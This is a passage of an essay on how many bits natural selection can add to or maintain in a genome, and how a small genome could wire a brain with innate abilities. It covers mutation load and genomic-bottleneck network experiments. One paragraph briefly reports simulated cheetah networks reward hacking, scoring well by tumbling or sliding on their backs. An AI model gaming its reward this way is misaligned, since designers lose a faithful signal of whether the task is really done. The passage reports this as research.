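Hledík's doctoral thesis, *Genetic information and biological optimization* (2024), identifies population size and the variance of fitness as the two main quantities that control how fast information accumulates. Geneticists have estimated both for humans. They often put the *effective population size* of our ancestors, meaning the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as it did in the real one, at around 10,000.

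The paper takes N = 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03 as its example. The ceiling is then 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations that is 6 × 10^8 bits, or 75 megabytes, a tenth of what the human genome can store.

A cost of 0.03 is not unreasonably high. Haldane cites a study of a London district in which 95.5% of all babies survived birth and the first month, compared with 98.5% of those who weighed between 7.5 and 8.5 pounds. The logarithm of the ratio of these survival rates gives a cost of at most 0.045 bits for selection on birth weight alone. The genetic part was certainly smaller, since much of the variation in birth weight does not come from the baby's genes.

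Hledík and colleagues warn that an actual gain of 75 megabytes in a million generations is unlikely. Some selection must have been strong, and strong selection adds information less efficiently. Selection also changes direction when the environment changes, so it may undo earlier gains. Some selection only removes harmful new mutations, which adds no new information. So 600 bits per generation is an upper limit, and the true rate could easily be a hundred times lower.

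### How much could have changed since the split from chimpanzees?

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, or about 300,000 generations ago. The totals below are for the whole body.

| Basis for the rate | Bits per generation | Total over 300,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane: one letter, or two bits, per 300 generations | 0.007 | 250 bytes |
| Kimura: gain in proportion to cost | 0.29 | 11 kilobytes |
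| One-bit rule | 1 | 37 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues: ceiling with C = 0.03 | 600 | 22 megabytes |

The figure in Haldane's row may be too low, because his replacements didn't have to be single letters. He also counted the duplication of a stretch of DNA as a replacement, and one duplication can add thousands of letters.

The figure in the last row is so large that it hardly limits anything. Human and chimpanzee genomes differ at roughly 35 million single letters, and about half of those changes happened on the human side. The human changes would take up about 23 megabytes if listed in the same way as the differences between a person's two copies of the genome. Selection could therefore have picked almost every one of them without exceeding the newer ceiling.

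Selection did not drive all of these changes, because most are in DNA where the sequence seems to make no difference, and they spread by chance. If we keep only a tenth of the list, to match the functional fraction of the genome, about 2.3 megabytes remain. Even this overstates selection's contribution, since functional DNA changes more slowly than the rest and some of its changes also spread by chance. Duplications and other large changes would add something. But for recent human evolution, the number of functional letters that changed is a tighter limit than the speed of selection.

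We can narrow these whole-body figures to drives with the same guesses as before, that the brain accounts for 10–80% of the information and drives for 1–50% of the brain's share. The one-bit rule then leaves 37 bytes to 15 kilobytes for everything new in human drives. The 2.3 megabytes of functional changes leave 2 to 900 kilobytes, and the 22-megabyte ceiling leaves 22 kilobytes to 9 megabytes.

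At 37 bytes, people could have no wholly new drives of any complexity. The previous section allowed one rule of 160 bytes for a simple drive, which is more than four times as much. Selection could still have adjusted the drives our ancestors already had. Setting the strength of an existing drive to one of 16 levels takes four bits, so 37 bytes would cover about 70 adjustments. The genome argument usually relies on this picture, in which people have an ape's drives at different settings and learn the rest.

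The one-bit limit leaves room for at most about 90 new drives of 160 bytes each, and the 22-megabyte limit leaves room for at least about 140. So the choice of limit matters a lot if drives got a very small share of the new information, and much less if they got a large share. Neither limit rules out the innate social desires that puzzled Sutskever, unless the drives' share was close to the minimum.

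The newer ceiling also suits some changes better than others. Selection achieves its high efficiency through small shifts at thousands of sites, which would suit a change of degree, such as a stronger liking for company. A drive that needs a new circuit may be harder to evolve, because its parts might have to appear together before they are useful. The real rate for that sort of change could be close to Worden's.

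Worden also argues against large leaps on grounds that don't depend on his speed limit. His target is a theory by the linguist Noam Chomsky and colleagues, in which the basic operation behind grammar appeared in a single event. He estimates that in a breeding population of about 10,000, the chance that at least one individual has a particular 24-bit improvement by luck is one in 2,000. If every generation is a fresh attempt, such an event becomes quite likely within a few thousand generations, so 24 bits is less of an obstacle than he suggests. But every ten additional bits make the chance about a thousand times smaller, and a 160-byte drive has 1,280 bits. Evolution would have to build such a drive in small steps, each useful or at least harmless.

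Natural selection may also have had much longer than 300,000 generations. Chimpanzees compete for rank and form alliances to get it, so a desire for social standing could well be older than the split between their line and ours. In that case, most of the desire's design already existed when the human line began.

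## How much information can selection keep in the face of mutation?

An ancient drive survives only if selection keeps removing damaged copies of the DNA it depends on. Parents' cells make about 1.2 errors per hundred million bases when they copy DNA for the next generation, so a child has around 70 new mutations. Most of these land in DNA with no function. The others would slowly erase useful information if nothing removed them, so the amount of information selection can maintain depends on how many of them it can remove.

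### One mutation, one death

The classic estimate of this bound goes back to an argument Haldane published in 1937, twenty years before his work on the cost of selection. In a stable population, harmful mutations must disappear as fast as they arise. A mutation that always kills its carrier disappears after one death. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 people, on average, before it causes a death. Failing to have children counts as a death here because it has the same effect on the next generation.

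A mild mutation therefore causes as many deaths in the long run as a severe one. According to a summary of the argument on LessWrong, glasses make short sight less dangerous and therefore more common, until the total harm returns to its original level.

If this is right, protecting a functional base takes the same amount of selection however important the base is. A population that can sustain the removal of about one harmful mutation per person per generation can protect about 1/μ bases, where μ is the chance of a mutation at each base.

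The chemist Manfred Eigen reached a similar figure in 1971 while studying the origin of life. The computer scientist Chris Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008), gives a short derivation. A copy of a genome with L sites is perfect with a probability of about e^(−Lμ). Suppose selection discards half the population in each generation. It can keep all the survivors identical to the best genome only if more than half of the copies are perfect, which requires

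L < ln 2/μ ≈ 0.69/μ.

Beyond this *error threshold*, mistakes build up faster than selection can remove them. The first self-copying molecules probably made many mistakes, so the threshold made it hard to explain how they could have grown long enough to do anything complicated.

The rule looks too strict for humans. *The Case for Junk DNA* calculates that if no more than one of the 70 to 150 new mutations per generation can be harmful, at most 1% of the genome could need an exact sequence. That is slightly less than the protein-coding part alone.

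The sudden collapse in Eigen's model also depends on an unusual assumption, that one genome is good and all the others are equally bad. In *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*, Altenberg (2019) shows that if each error instead multiplies fitness by the same factor, information declines gradually as the mutation rate rises, and genomes can be any length. One of his examples has 10,000 two-letter sites and an error rate of 1%, at which Eigen's model would limit the genome to about 70 sites. If each error lowers fitness by 10%, selection can maintain about 5,600 bits by Altenberg's equations.

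But the average member of that population is about 10^40 times less fit than a perfect one. This is possible in the model because the population is infinite and only relative fitness matters. The dispute about mutation load, discussed below, is about whether a real species could tolerate such a gap.

### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky combined "one mutation, one death" with the one-bit rule. He assumed a selection pressure on mammals of about one bit per generation and an error rate of 10^-8 per base. From these he concluded that selection could support about 10^8 meaningful bases. At two bits per base, that is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes.

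He inferred that nearly all the DNA that looks like junk really is junk. He also thought that evolution had probably reached the bound within a hundred million generations of the first multicellular organisms, and had since been replacing old complexity with new. The Human Genome Project's finding that people have only about 25,000 protein-coding genes seemed consistent with this view.

The objection mentioned earlier, that a few bits of selection could give a function to many bases, came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He imagined a program in which most of the code appears at random or follows automatically from earlier code, while the programmer gets only K chances to set a bit. Far more than K bits of the finished program could do something useful, because the chosen bits interact with the random ones. Yudkowsky replied that every functional base still needs protection from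 copying errors, however it got there. Aaronson then reread the essay and agreed that this argument was much stronger than the one he had attacked.

He still saw a loophole. Engineers protect data with error-correcting codes, which add extra bits so a reader can detect damage and undo it. A genome with such a code could hold far more than 10^8 functional bases. Neither of them thought evolution had produced one, and both pointed out that a code that worked too well would also block useful mutations.

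A simulation disproved the figure. Another commenter had brought up MacKay's work on sex, and Yudkowsky found it persuasive enough to test with a short program. Each pair of parents had four children, and the better half of the children survived, which is one bit of selection. With a mutation rate of 0.1, the population should have kept about 10 good bits, but it kept 20.

The computer engineer Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster and ran it with 1,000 organisms with 1,000 sites each, at mutation rates from 3% to 14%. The number of good bits grew in proportion to 1/μ² instead of 1/μ. At a mutation rate of 0.5%, the organisms kept about 947 of the 1,000 sites, while the 1/μ rule would have limited them to 200.

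When a later commenter removed sexual reproduction from the simulation, the earlier limit applied again. The population kept 6 bits at a mutation rate of 0.1, 12 or 13 at 0.05, and 27 at 0.025, close to the 7, 14 and 28 bits that Eigen's threshold gives.

Yudkowsky added a notice to the essay saying his calculation had failed, and suggested that people cite only Williams's arguments and the gene count. He kept the idea that some bound exists, and wondered why a genome would have so few genes if all of it could be meaningful. The estimates described earlier, 253 million and 332 million constrained bases, came later and are about two and a half and three times his maximum.

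### Many mutations per death

In Dai's simulation, a single death can remove many mutations at once, although one mutation may still cause one death on average, in the sense that every mutation eventually disappears. Suppose organisms carry an average of 100 harmful mutations, with a standard deviation of about 10. The organisms that die tend to be those with the most mutations. Removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about eight.

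More generally, the number of mutations selection can remove per organism grows with the square root of the number present. If μ is the mutation rate per site, a genome with G sites gains μG new mutations in each generation and can lose on the order of √G, so gains and losses balance when G is around 1/μ². As in MacKay's model, this balance is possible only if sex keeps restoring the variation that selection uses up.

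Watkins analysed the same effect by imagining a geneticist, Alice, who is in prison and can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. After many generations she releases them, and her colleague Bob catches one and reads its genome. The most information Alice can send Bob this way is also the most that selection can store and maintain in a genome. If the flies reproduce asexually, the limit is of the order of (ln N)/μ bits, where N is the population size. If they reproduce sexually, it can reach about 0.11/μ² bits.

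At the human error rate, that would be 100 terabytes. No human population could get near this, because reaching it would require a genome of several thousand trillion sites and more than 20 million breeding individuals. Watkins also simplified the mathematics by assuming that each child draws its genes from the whole parental generation. When he simulated children with two parents, the capacity was somewhat lower, but the advantage of sex remained large.

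The maximum occurs when selection barely affects any one site and the message is spread very thinly over a long genome. Watkins compares this to an error-correcting code, because damage to a few sites hardly matters. Aaronson's loophole may therefore exist without the special cellular machinery he thought it would require. Watkins finds it plausible that real genomes work this way, but his model shows only that they could.

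Peck and Waxman also argued in their 2010 paper "Is Life Impossible?" that sex lets a population maintain more information.

### What weak selection can hold

A breeding population of 20 million is much larger than our ancestors' effective population of about 10,000. Hledík and colleagues calculated how many bits selection can maintain in smaller populations per unit of the cost of selection. This cost is the amount of variation in relative fitness that selection uses up in a generation.

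Take a site with two possible letters, one better than the other. If selection is very strong, it removes every harmful mutation as soon as it appears. Such mutations arise Nμ times per generation and removing each one costs about 1/(N ln 2), so the total cost is μ/ln 2. This keeps the site at the better letter and so holds one bit. Strong selection therefore holds

ln 2/μ bits per unit of cost,

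which is the old limit again.

Now suppose that selection is weak, so that the better letter raises fitness by a small fraction s, with Ns well below 1. The site then holds about N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits and costs about Nμs²/(2 ln 2). Dividing one by the other gives N/μ. A correction for the variation that mutation keeps in the population turns this into

N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)] bits per unit of cost.

Weak selection keeps information roughly N times more efficiently than strong selection, for much the same reason as when it adds information. Strong selection acts even against the mutations that chance alone would eliminate, which are nearly all new ones. Weak selection only has to lower the small chance that a mutation succeeds in the long term.

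The 1,000-site simulation described earlier tested this formula with a population of 40 and an error rate of 0.0005 per site. The population maintained 88 bits at a cost of 0.0012, or about 71,000 bits per unit of cost, close to the 74,000 that the formula predicts. At the rate for strong selection, the same cost would have maintained fewer than two bits.

For humans, N = 10,000 and μ = 1.2 × 10^-8 give about 8 × 10^11 bits per unit of cost. At the cost of 0.03 used in the previous section, selection could keep 25 billion bits, or about 3.1 gigabytes, which is four times what the genome can store.

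The formula strictly applies only to sites that each hold a small fraction of a bit, and such sites could not fill a genome with information. But slightly stronger selection has nearly as low a cost. In the same model, a site where Ns is 2 holds about 0.87 bits out of a possible one, and three billion such sites would have a total cost of only about 0.005.

These calculations treat sites as independent, and Hledík and colleagues give several reasons why real genomes may keep less information. Parents pass on neighbouring stretches of DNA together (*linkage*), so a good letter may stay beside a bad one for many generations. Interactions between genes can also reduce how much information is kept. Some sites are probably under strong selection, and maintaining them uses far more of the available selection.

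In a second set of simulations, with 10,000 sites, populations held less information at any given cost without recombination. Even with recombination, the sites began to interfere with one another once the total cost reached about 0.1. Populations held less information under very strong selection than under moderate selection, because very strong selection removed useful variation at other sites.

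There is also no general theorem for how much information selection can maintain. Hledík and colleagues proved a limit on how fast information can accumulate, but they say an equivalent proof for maintenance seems out of reach for now. Their figure of 8 × 10^11 bits per unit of cost is what one favourable arrangement could achieve, which is enough to show that mutation alone does not impose a limit of 25 megabytes.

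### Does a large functional genome need too many children?

The other way to put an upper limit on the functional fraction of the genome is to calculate how many children people must have to keep the population constant. Harmful mutations lower a population's average fitness below that of an individual with none, and geneticists call the shortfall *mutation load*. In Graur (2017), *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, average fitness is (1 − 2μ_d)^n times that of an individual with no harmful mutations, where n is the number of functional sites and μ_d is the rate of harmful mutations at each. The lower the average fitness, the more children people must have.

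Past human populations replaced themselves with about 2.1 to 3.5 children per couple, and Graur takes four as the highest average a population could tolerate. From this limit, he concludes that at most 15% of the genome can be functional. If 80% were functional, as ENCODE claimed, each couple would need to have 102 children, of whom 100 would die or fail to reproduce.

This calculation uses the most lenient assumptions available. Graur takes the lowest estimate of the mutation rate and assumes that only 4% of mutations in functional DNA are harmful, although he cites evidence that the share is about 40%. At 40%, each couple in his model would need to have 24 children even if only 5% of the genome were functional, and comparisons between genomes suggest that 8% to 12% is. He infers that harmful mutations must be rarer than the evidence indicates, but it seems at least as likely that the model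 is wrong.

Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, argue that it is a mistake to compare people with a perfect individual who has no harmful variants, because no such person will ever exist. In one example, 5% of the genome is functional and a single copy of each harmful variant lowers fitness by 0.5%. The average person then carries about 320 harmful variants. The person with the fewest in a billion carries about 230, and the chance of carrying none is e^-320, or about one in 10^139.

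The fittest real person has only 1.56 times as many surviving children as the average. Graur's reasoning would require about ten children per couple because it compares the average with a person who has no harmful mutations, who would have 4.95 times as many. No such person is ever born, so couples don't need ten children.

In general, they estimate the relative fitness of the best person in a billion as

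e^(5√(nμ_d s)),

where s is now the loss of fitness from two copies of a harmful variant. The table gives their results for a harmful mutation rate of 5 × 10^-9 per site.

| Functional share of genome | Perfect person, relative to average | Best real person, if s = 0.01 | Best real person, if s = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.95 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 24 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| 50% | 8.9 million | 4.11 | 1.56 |
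| 100% | 7.9 × 10^13 | 7.39 | 1.88 |

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues also think Graur counted the two copies of each site as separate sites, which would make his limits on the functional fraction too low by a factor of two. According to the forum thread *Limits on functional fraction of human genome?*, Graur said he had reviewed their paper and approved it without changes.

Their answer depends heavily on s, which geneticists know only roughly. If s were 0.01 and the whole genome were functional, the fittest person would need more than seven times the average number of surviving children, which is hard to believe. They also assume that the population stays the same size on average, so a mutation matters only if it changes how well an individual does relative to others. This is reasonable for a mutation that makes a stag lose a fight, since another stag wins it. But enough mutations that kill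 embryos could shrink a species even if all its members were equally affected.

A related problem is that some harmful mutations are too weak for selection to remove. In 1995 the geneticist Alexey Kondrashov asked why these mutations had not killed us a hundred times over. Hledík and colleagues suggest this is partly because selection can still make each one slightly rarer, and the small effects add up, as they did in the 88-bit simulation.

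Galeota-Sprung and colleagues argue that mutation load gives little reason to think that only a small fraction of the genome is functional. They still find many of the criticisms of ENCODE well founded and say that the true fraction may be quite low.

### Which limit comes first?

With sex and fairly weak selection, the level at which the leaking bucket would stop filling is probably above its rim. The storage bound of 764 megabytes is then the firmer ceiling, and the functional fraction puts the actual contents much lower, at no more than 63 to 83 megabytes for the constrained bases. (Many weakly selected sites elsewhere could add to this.)

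Geneticists have measured the functional fraction of the genome, but the theory of mutation does not explain why it is so small. Part of the reason may be that transposable elements copy themselves whether or not they are useful to the organism. That would also answer Yudkowsky's question about the gene count, since a genome can be long without selection having put its length to use.

Even by the older estimate, selection could protect the information for innate drives from mutation. Under strong selection, one unit of cost per generation maintains about 58 million bits. A hundred drives of 160 bytes each would take up 128,000 bits, so maintaining them all would require a cost of about 0.002 per generation, less than a tenth of the 0.03 assumed above.

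## How can so small a genome build a brain with innate abilities?

The human brain has far more connections than the genome has base pairs, so the genome cannot hold a list of them. Yet colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. The usual explanation is that genes hold rules for wiring a brain. Several groups have recently tested how much ability a short set of rules can produce. Their results bear on step 5 of the argument about values, which infers from a short innate description that learning supplies most of the rest.

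### The genomic bottleneck in numbers

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which make about 91,000 ordered pairs. A full wiring list takes about 9 × 10^4 bits, one per pair to record whether the first neuron connects to the second. The worm's genome can store about 2 × 10^8 bits, more than 2,000 times as much, so it could also hold the strength of every connection. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of at least 10^15 bits for the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has about 10^10 neurons.

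The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, counts 10^11 neurons in the whole brain, with about a thousand connections each. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes log2 10^11, or about 37 bits, so a list of all 10^14 connections takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times the storage bound. Zador calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*.

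The gap is even larger if we count only functional information. The brain's share of that came to between 1.6 and 50 megabytes, so the list is between 9 million and 290 million times longer.

These figures overstate the problem because they include random connections, which take as much space to list as any others but don't have to be specified by genes. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, point out that even genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions develop differently. The 460 terabytes describe one adult brain, including its memories and the connections that formed by chance. The genome only has to specify what the newborn brains of a species have in common, and nobody knows how long a description of that would be.

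### Do animals really start with working circuits?

Fast learning is unlikely to explain at least one behavior of young animals, the burrowing of deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. In experiments Zador describes, pups of one species raised by a mother of another later dug the kind of burrow their biological parents would have dug.

Fostering rules out learning from the mother, but the activity of a pup's own neurons could still shape its circuits as it develops. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, blocked this activity in larval zebrafish. These fish turn and swim with a moving scene, which keeps them from drifting away in a stream.

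The researchers kept the fish in tricaine, a drug that blocks nerve impulses, from 36 hours after fertilisation until the sixth day. The main visual circuits form during this period. Once the drug had washed out, the fish turned in the correct direction 75–90% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Normally raised fish scored about 97%, and fish raised in total darkness scored about 95%. Brain imaging showed that cells in the drugged fish already responded selectively to leftward or rightward motion.

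The drugged fish swam at most half as often as normal fish, partly because their bodies had not formed properly. But their circuit for judging motion had developed with almost no neural activity to guide it.

There is similar evidence from mammals, though for a simpler ability. In ferrets, cells in the visual cortex come to prefer lines at particular angles before the eyes open. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) note in *Complex computation from developmental priors* that this happens even when experimenters silence the brain's spontaneous activity.

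### Rules in place of lists

Zador concludes that large genomes encode rules for wiring. His simplest example is a rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. This one-sentence rule produces a regular grid of any size, though he admits such a nervous system would probably not be very interesting.

More useful rules depend on what kind of cell each neuron is. Neurons carry proteins on their surfaces, and a growing nerve fibre can recognise suitable partners by the proteins they carry. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues write this as

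W = XOXᵀ,

where X records which neurons have which genes switched on, O records which genes attract which, and W is the resulting table of connections.

Suppose that 1,000 neurons have gene A switched on, another 1,000 have gene B switched on, and the only rule in O is that A-neurons connect to B-neurons. This rule produces a million connections. Listing them pair by pair would take four million bits, one for each ordered pair among the 2,000 neurons. The table O has only four entries, but recording the neurons' types in X still takes one bit per neuron.

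The genome can omit most of that information if a neuron's position determines its type. Each gene can be most active at one point in the brain, with its activity fading with distance. Describing this pattern takes two numbers for the position of the centre and one for the spread. With two genes, the whole rule for assigning types needs ten numbers, whether there are two thousand neurons or two billion.

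Real brains seem to follow such rules, at least roughly. *A data-driven framework linking the connectome to spatial gene expression gradients* matched gene activity to wiring across the mouse brain and found gradients that capture major aspects of it. But at a finer scale, *Structural characteristics of local cortical networks wired by distance dependent connectivity rules* describes the findings on local wiring in the cortex as varied and controversial. One reason is that no simple instrument can observe both a synapse, which is about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and a neuron's branches, which can extend for centimetres.

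### A small network that wires a large one

Short rules can produce a grid with many connections, but the grid does nothing useful. Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether short rules could also produce a network that performs a task before any training.

They used artificial neural networks, in which simple units pass numbers to one another and each connection has a strength, called a *weight*. Their *p-network* (p for phenotype) performs the task, and a much smaller *g-network* (g for genome) sets the p-network's weights. Every unit in the p-network has a label, such as a string of ten binary digits, which loosely represents the molecules on a cell's surface. The g-network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair sets all the p-network's weights.

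The aim is to find a genome G that minimises

J = E₀(G) + γH(G),

where E₀ is the p-network's error before any training, H is the amount of information in the genome, and γ sets how heavily size counts against accuracy. In practice, the researchers chose a size for the g-network, measured by its number of adjustable parameters, and then made the error as small as they could.

They trained the two networks in alternation:

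1. Give the p-network random weights and train it briefly on the task.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the p-network's new weights from the labels.
3. Replace the p-network's weights with the g-network's approximation, and train the p-network again from there.

They repeated the last two steps for 500 rounds in the image tasks. A p-network can usually solve a task with many sets of weights, and the repetition pushes it toward a set that the small g-network can reproduce.

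The table shows how well the generated networks sorted images they had never seen. Both tasks have ten categories, so guessing gives 10%.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | about 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | about 98% |
| CIFAR-10 (color photographs of animals and vehicles) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

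As a control, the researchers shuffled the weights that the g-network had produced for the digit task. Accuracy fell to 10%, so the network's ability depended on which connections had which weights, not just on the overall mix of strong and weak ones.

The compression figures somewhat overstate what the method achieves, because the p-network for digits was much larger than the task requires. It had 636,010 parameters, about 322 times as many as the 1,973-parameter g-network that reached 94% accuracy. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues also trained a network with no middle layer, which reached 93% with 7,840 weights, only about four times as many parameters as the g-network. Engineers can often delete 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. Brains may have spare capacity too, but the 322-fold figure doesn't show how far a genome could compress one.

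Compression ratios were larger for video games. In *BeamRider*, where the player shoots down enemy ships, a p-network with 3.3 million parameters played almost as well from its first game as a trained one, even after about 3,500-fold compression, which leaves a genome of fewer than a thousand numbers. *Space Invaders* gave similar results.

Another task was to make a simulated cheetah run forward as fast as possible. Networks that started from random weights often scored well in odd ways, such as tumbling on their heads or sliding on their backs. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the system's designers did not intend. Networks that had passed through a g-network ran normally, and none appeared to reward-hack.

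Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck discourages solutions that depend on quirks of the task. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The cheetah's network had only 6,092 parameters, the compression was only 4.9-fold, and the learning curves come from four training runs. Other ways of keeping the weights simple might work just as well.

### Does a compressed start help with new problems?

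If compression keeps only the most general features of a task, a compressed network should also do better on related tasks. Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with pictures of clothing in the same format as the digits. The network that started with compressed knowledge of digits learned to sort clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights, as if it had to unlearn the digits first. The researchers think this happened because the tasks are too simple to require any general knowledge of images.

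Results were better on a harder pair of tasks. A network compressed on the CIFAR-10 photographs then learned to recognize house numbers in street photographs as quickly as a network that had inherited all the original weights, although its genome was 92 times smaller.

The benefit came from the early layers, which usually pick out simple features such as edges. A network that inherited only its first layer through a g-network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the training data, compared with 4.8 for one that inherited that layer's weights directly. Networks that inherited only the last two layers learned more slowly than networks that inherited nothing.

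Compression also helped the simulated cheetah adapt to change. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed network did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts. An uncompressed network that had learned under normal gravity took much longer, because its odd gaits no longer worked.

On the original photograph task, though, compression only raised a network's starting accuracy. From any given level of accuracy, the network improved at the same rate as one that had started with random weights. This matters for the argument about values because a prior could shape what people come to want either by supplying abilities at birth or by making some things much easier to learn than others.

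Barabási, Beynon and colleagues tested ease of learning by adjusting wiring rules so that the resulting network would do well after two small learning steps. They then gave it one example each of five unfamiliar letters from the world's alphabets. With a tenth of the usual parameters, the network identified 90.5% of new examples correctly, compared with 89.5% for a network whose weights the researchers had optimised directly. With a thousandth, it identified 83.2%. So a short genome can encode a readiness to learn, if selection favours it.

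### How much do these experiments resemble evolution?

Shuvaev and colleagues adjusted both the g-network and the p-network by gradient descent, a method that calculates how to change each number slightly to reduce the error. Evolution can't calculate which changes will help, so it has to try variants. Their g-network also copies weights that the p-network has learned, as if children inherited what their parents had learned. They concede that this is biologically unrealistic, but argue that evolution can get a similar result through the *Baldwin effect*, in which individuals that learn something quickly do better, and later generations need less and less learning.

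The researchers also kept each p-network's overall design, such as the layers suited to images, and did not count it as part of the genome. An animal's genome would have to provide for that design too.

Later and parallel work removes some of these differences. The wiring-rule method of Barabási, Beynon and colleagues never copies learned weights. It builds a network from the rules, measures the error, adjusts the rules and discards the network. With genes active around points in space, the method used about 160 numbers to reach just over 80% accuracy on handwritten digits, slightly better than the g-network did with 613. The method still uses gradients. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs it reached only 52.5%, but a standard network with the same design and number of parameters did no better.

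Simple behaviors can evolve without gradients. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) evolved populations of 100 genomes over 200 generations, using random mutation, mixing of parents' genes, and selection. Each genome was a small network that took the positions of two neurons and the animal's age, and output whether the two should connect and how strongly. Simulated animals wired by the evolved genomes followed a moving scene, as the zebrafish do, or swam toward a light.

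These simulated brains also grew, in one case from 20 internal neurons to 296. Genomes that the researchers selected at a single age generally failed at other ages. Selection at three ages was often enough for an animal to behave well at all the ages in between, so one short genome could describe a series of different brains. But the researchers decided in advance where and when each neuron would appear, and only the connections evolved.

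In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026) also let the genome control how the network grows. Each genome has 54 numbers, which control how simulated chemicals spread from a single starting cell, when cells divide, and where nerve fibres grow. They generated 50,000 genomes at random and had each resulting network try to balance a pole on a moving cart. About 95% did badly, but 769 were nearly perfect.

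So about one random genome in 65 already encoded the skill. Picking out one of these takes log2 65, or about six bits, by the measure of selection used earlier. A genome of 54 numbers holds far more information than that, but selection would not have to supply most of it, because the rules of growth make working networks fairly common. Pole balancing is an easy task, and researchers designed those rules, so a real drive could require enormously more bits. But the example shows that an innate skill can require few bits of selection when development already tends to produce useful structures.

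Medvid and colleagues then let the connections change with use. This helped many networks that were already competent but did not fix badly wired ones. Their learning rule had no reward signal, so the result doesn't show that learning in general cannot make up for poor initial wiring.

Very short genomes do have limits. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, Lachi, Huang and colleagues modeled a genome that sets only the average strength of connections between cell types and how much that strength varies, leaving each individual connection to chance. At high compression, this worked better than specifying every connection exactly. But in simulated walking animals, performance before training dropped sharply with fewer than about 16 cell types. Even without compression, their simulated cheetah reached only about 45% of the score of a conventionally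 trained one.

Harder tasks do not always need a longer genome. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to keep track of up to 40 recent digits, adding a copy of the same module for each extra digit. A small generator set the connections between modules. It hardly had to grow as the task became harder, because it reused nearly the same pattern each time. Gene duplication can do something similar in evolution. The team also used gradient descent, and some of their generators took a long time to start learning.

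### The genome as a generative programme

In all these models, a short code can produce a large network only through a decoder, the procedure that turns the code into the network, and in an animal that procedure is development.

Mitchell and Cheney argue that "blueprint" is a poor description of the genome. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, whereas most genes affect many traits and most traits depend on many genes. They prefer "recipe", because a cake recipe can leave out the chemistry of baking. Similarly, the genome doesn't have to describe how proteins fold or how cells stick together, because physics determines both.

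They propose that the genome is a *generative model*, like the AI systems that produce new pictures of horses after training on many existing ones. Many such systems have an encoder that compresses each picture into a short code and a decoder that expands the code into a picture. In their analogy, evolution is the encoder, DNA is the short code, and the growing embryo is the decoder. Unlike the software, an embryo has to build its decoder as it grows. Each new type of cell contains different proteins, so it uses different parts of the same DNA.

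The comparison also suggests how evolution could change one trait without disturbing all the others. In some systems that generate faces, no single number in the code represents age, but changing the numbers in a particular combination makes a face older without altering anything else. If genomes work the same way, selection could strengthen one drive by slightly shifting the frequencies of thousands of variants, even though each variant affects many traits.

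This analogy gives no estimate of how much information the brain needs. Mitchell and Cheney list as open questions what form the information takes and how much physics contributes to development. Physics alone cannot determine the result, since kittens grow into cats and puppies into dogs under the same physics.

### Why few bits need not mean a weak prior

A genome with *n* bits can pick out one of 2^*n* possible brains, but *n* doesn't limit how elaborate that brain is. Similarly, the million digits of pi in the first section have a short description. At 32 bits per number, the pole-balancing genome is 216 bytes, not much more than the 160-byte allowance for a simple drive in earlier sections. The program that grows a network from this genome is much longer, but every genome can use the same program, just as every drive can use the same brain-building machinery.

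A small genome can't specify a large amount of arbitrary detail. No compact set of rules could give a newborn the equivalent of a telephone directory, because the numbers in it follow no pattern. Compact rules must be able to produce any innate ability. The experiments suggest that such rules can produce a fair amount, including walking and following a moving scene, but don't show that they can produce anything as complicated as a human social desire.

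Some short rules produce rich results only because much learning follows. Zador's example is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. It fits in a sentence, but nearly all the skill comes from the search it starts. Many innate structures in animals probably also combine a short rule with learning. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but what each map contains depends on where the rat has been.

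Like Baum, Zador thinks a short genome may be an advantage, because it favours general rules. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so humans could have evolved a longer one. Much of the lungfish's DNA may have no function, but the example does suggest that if the innate part of the brain is small, a shortage of DNA is not the reason.

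## How can genes make a brain want particular things?

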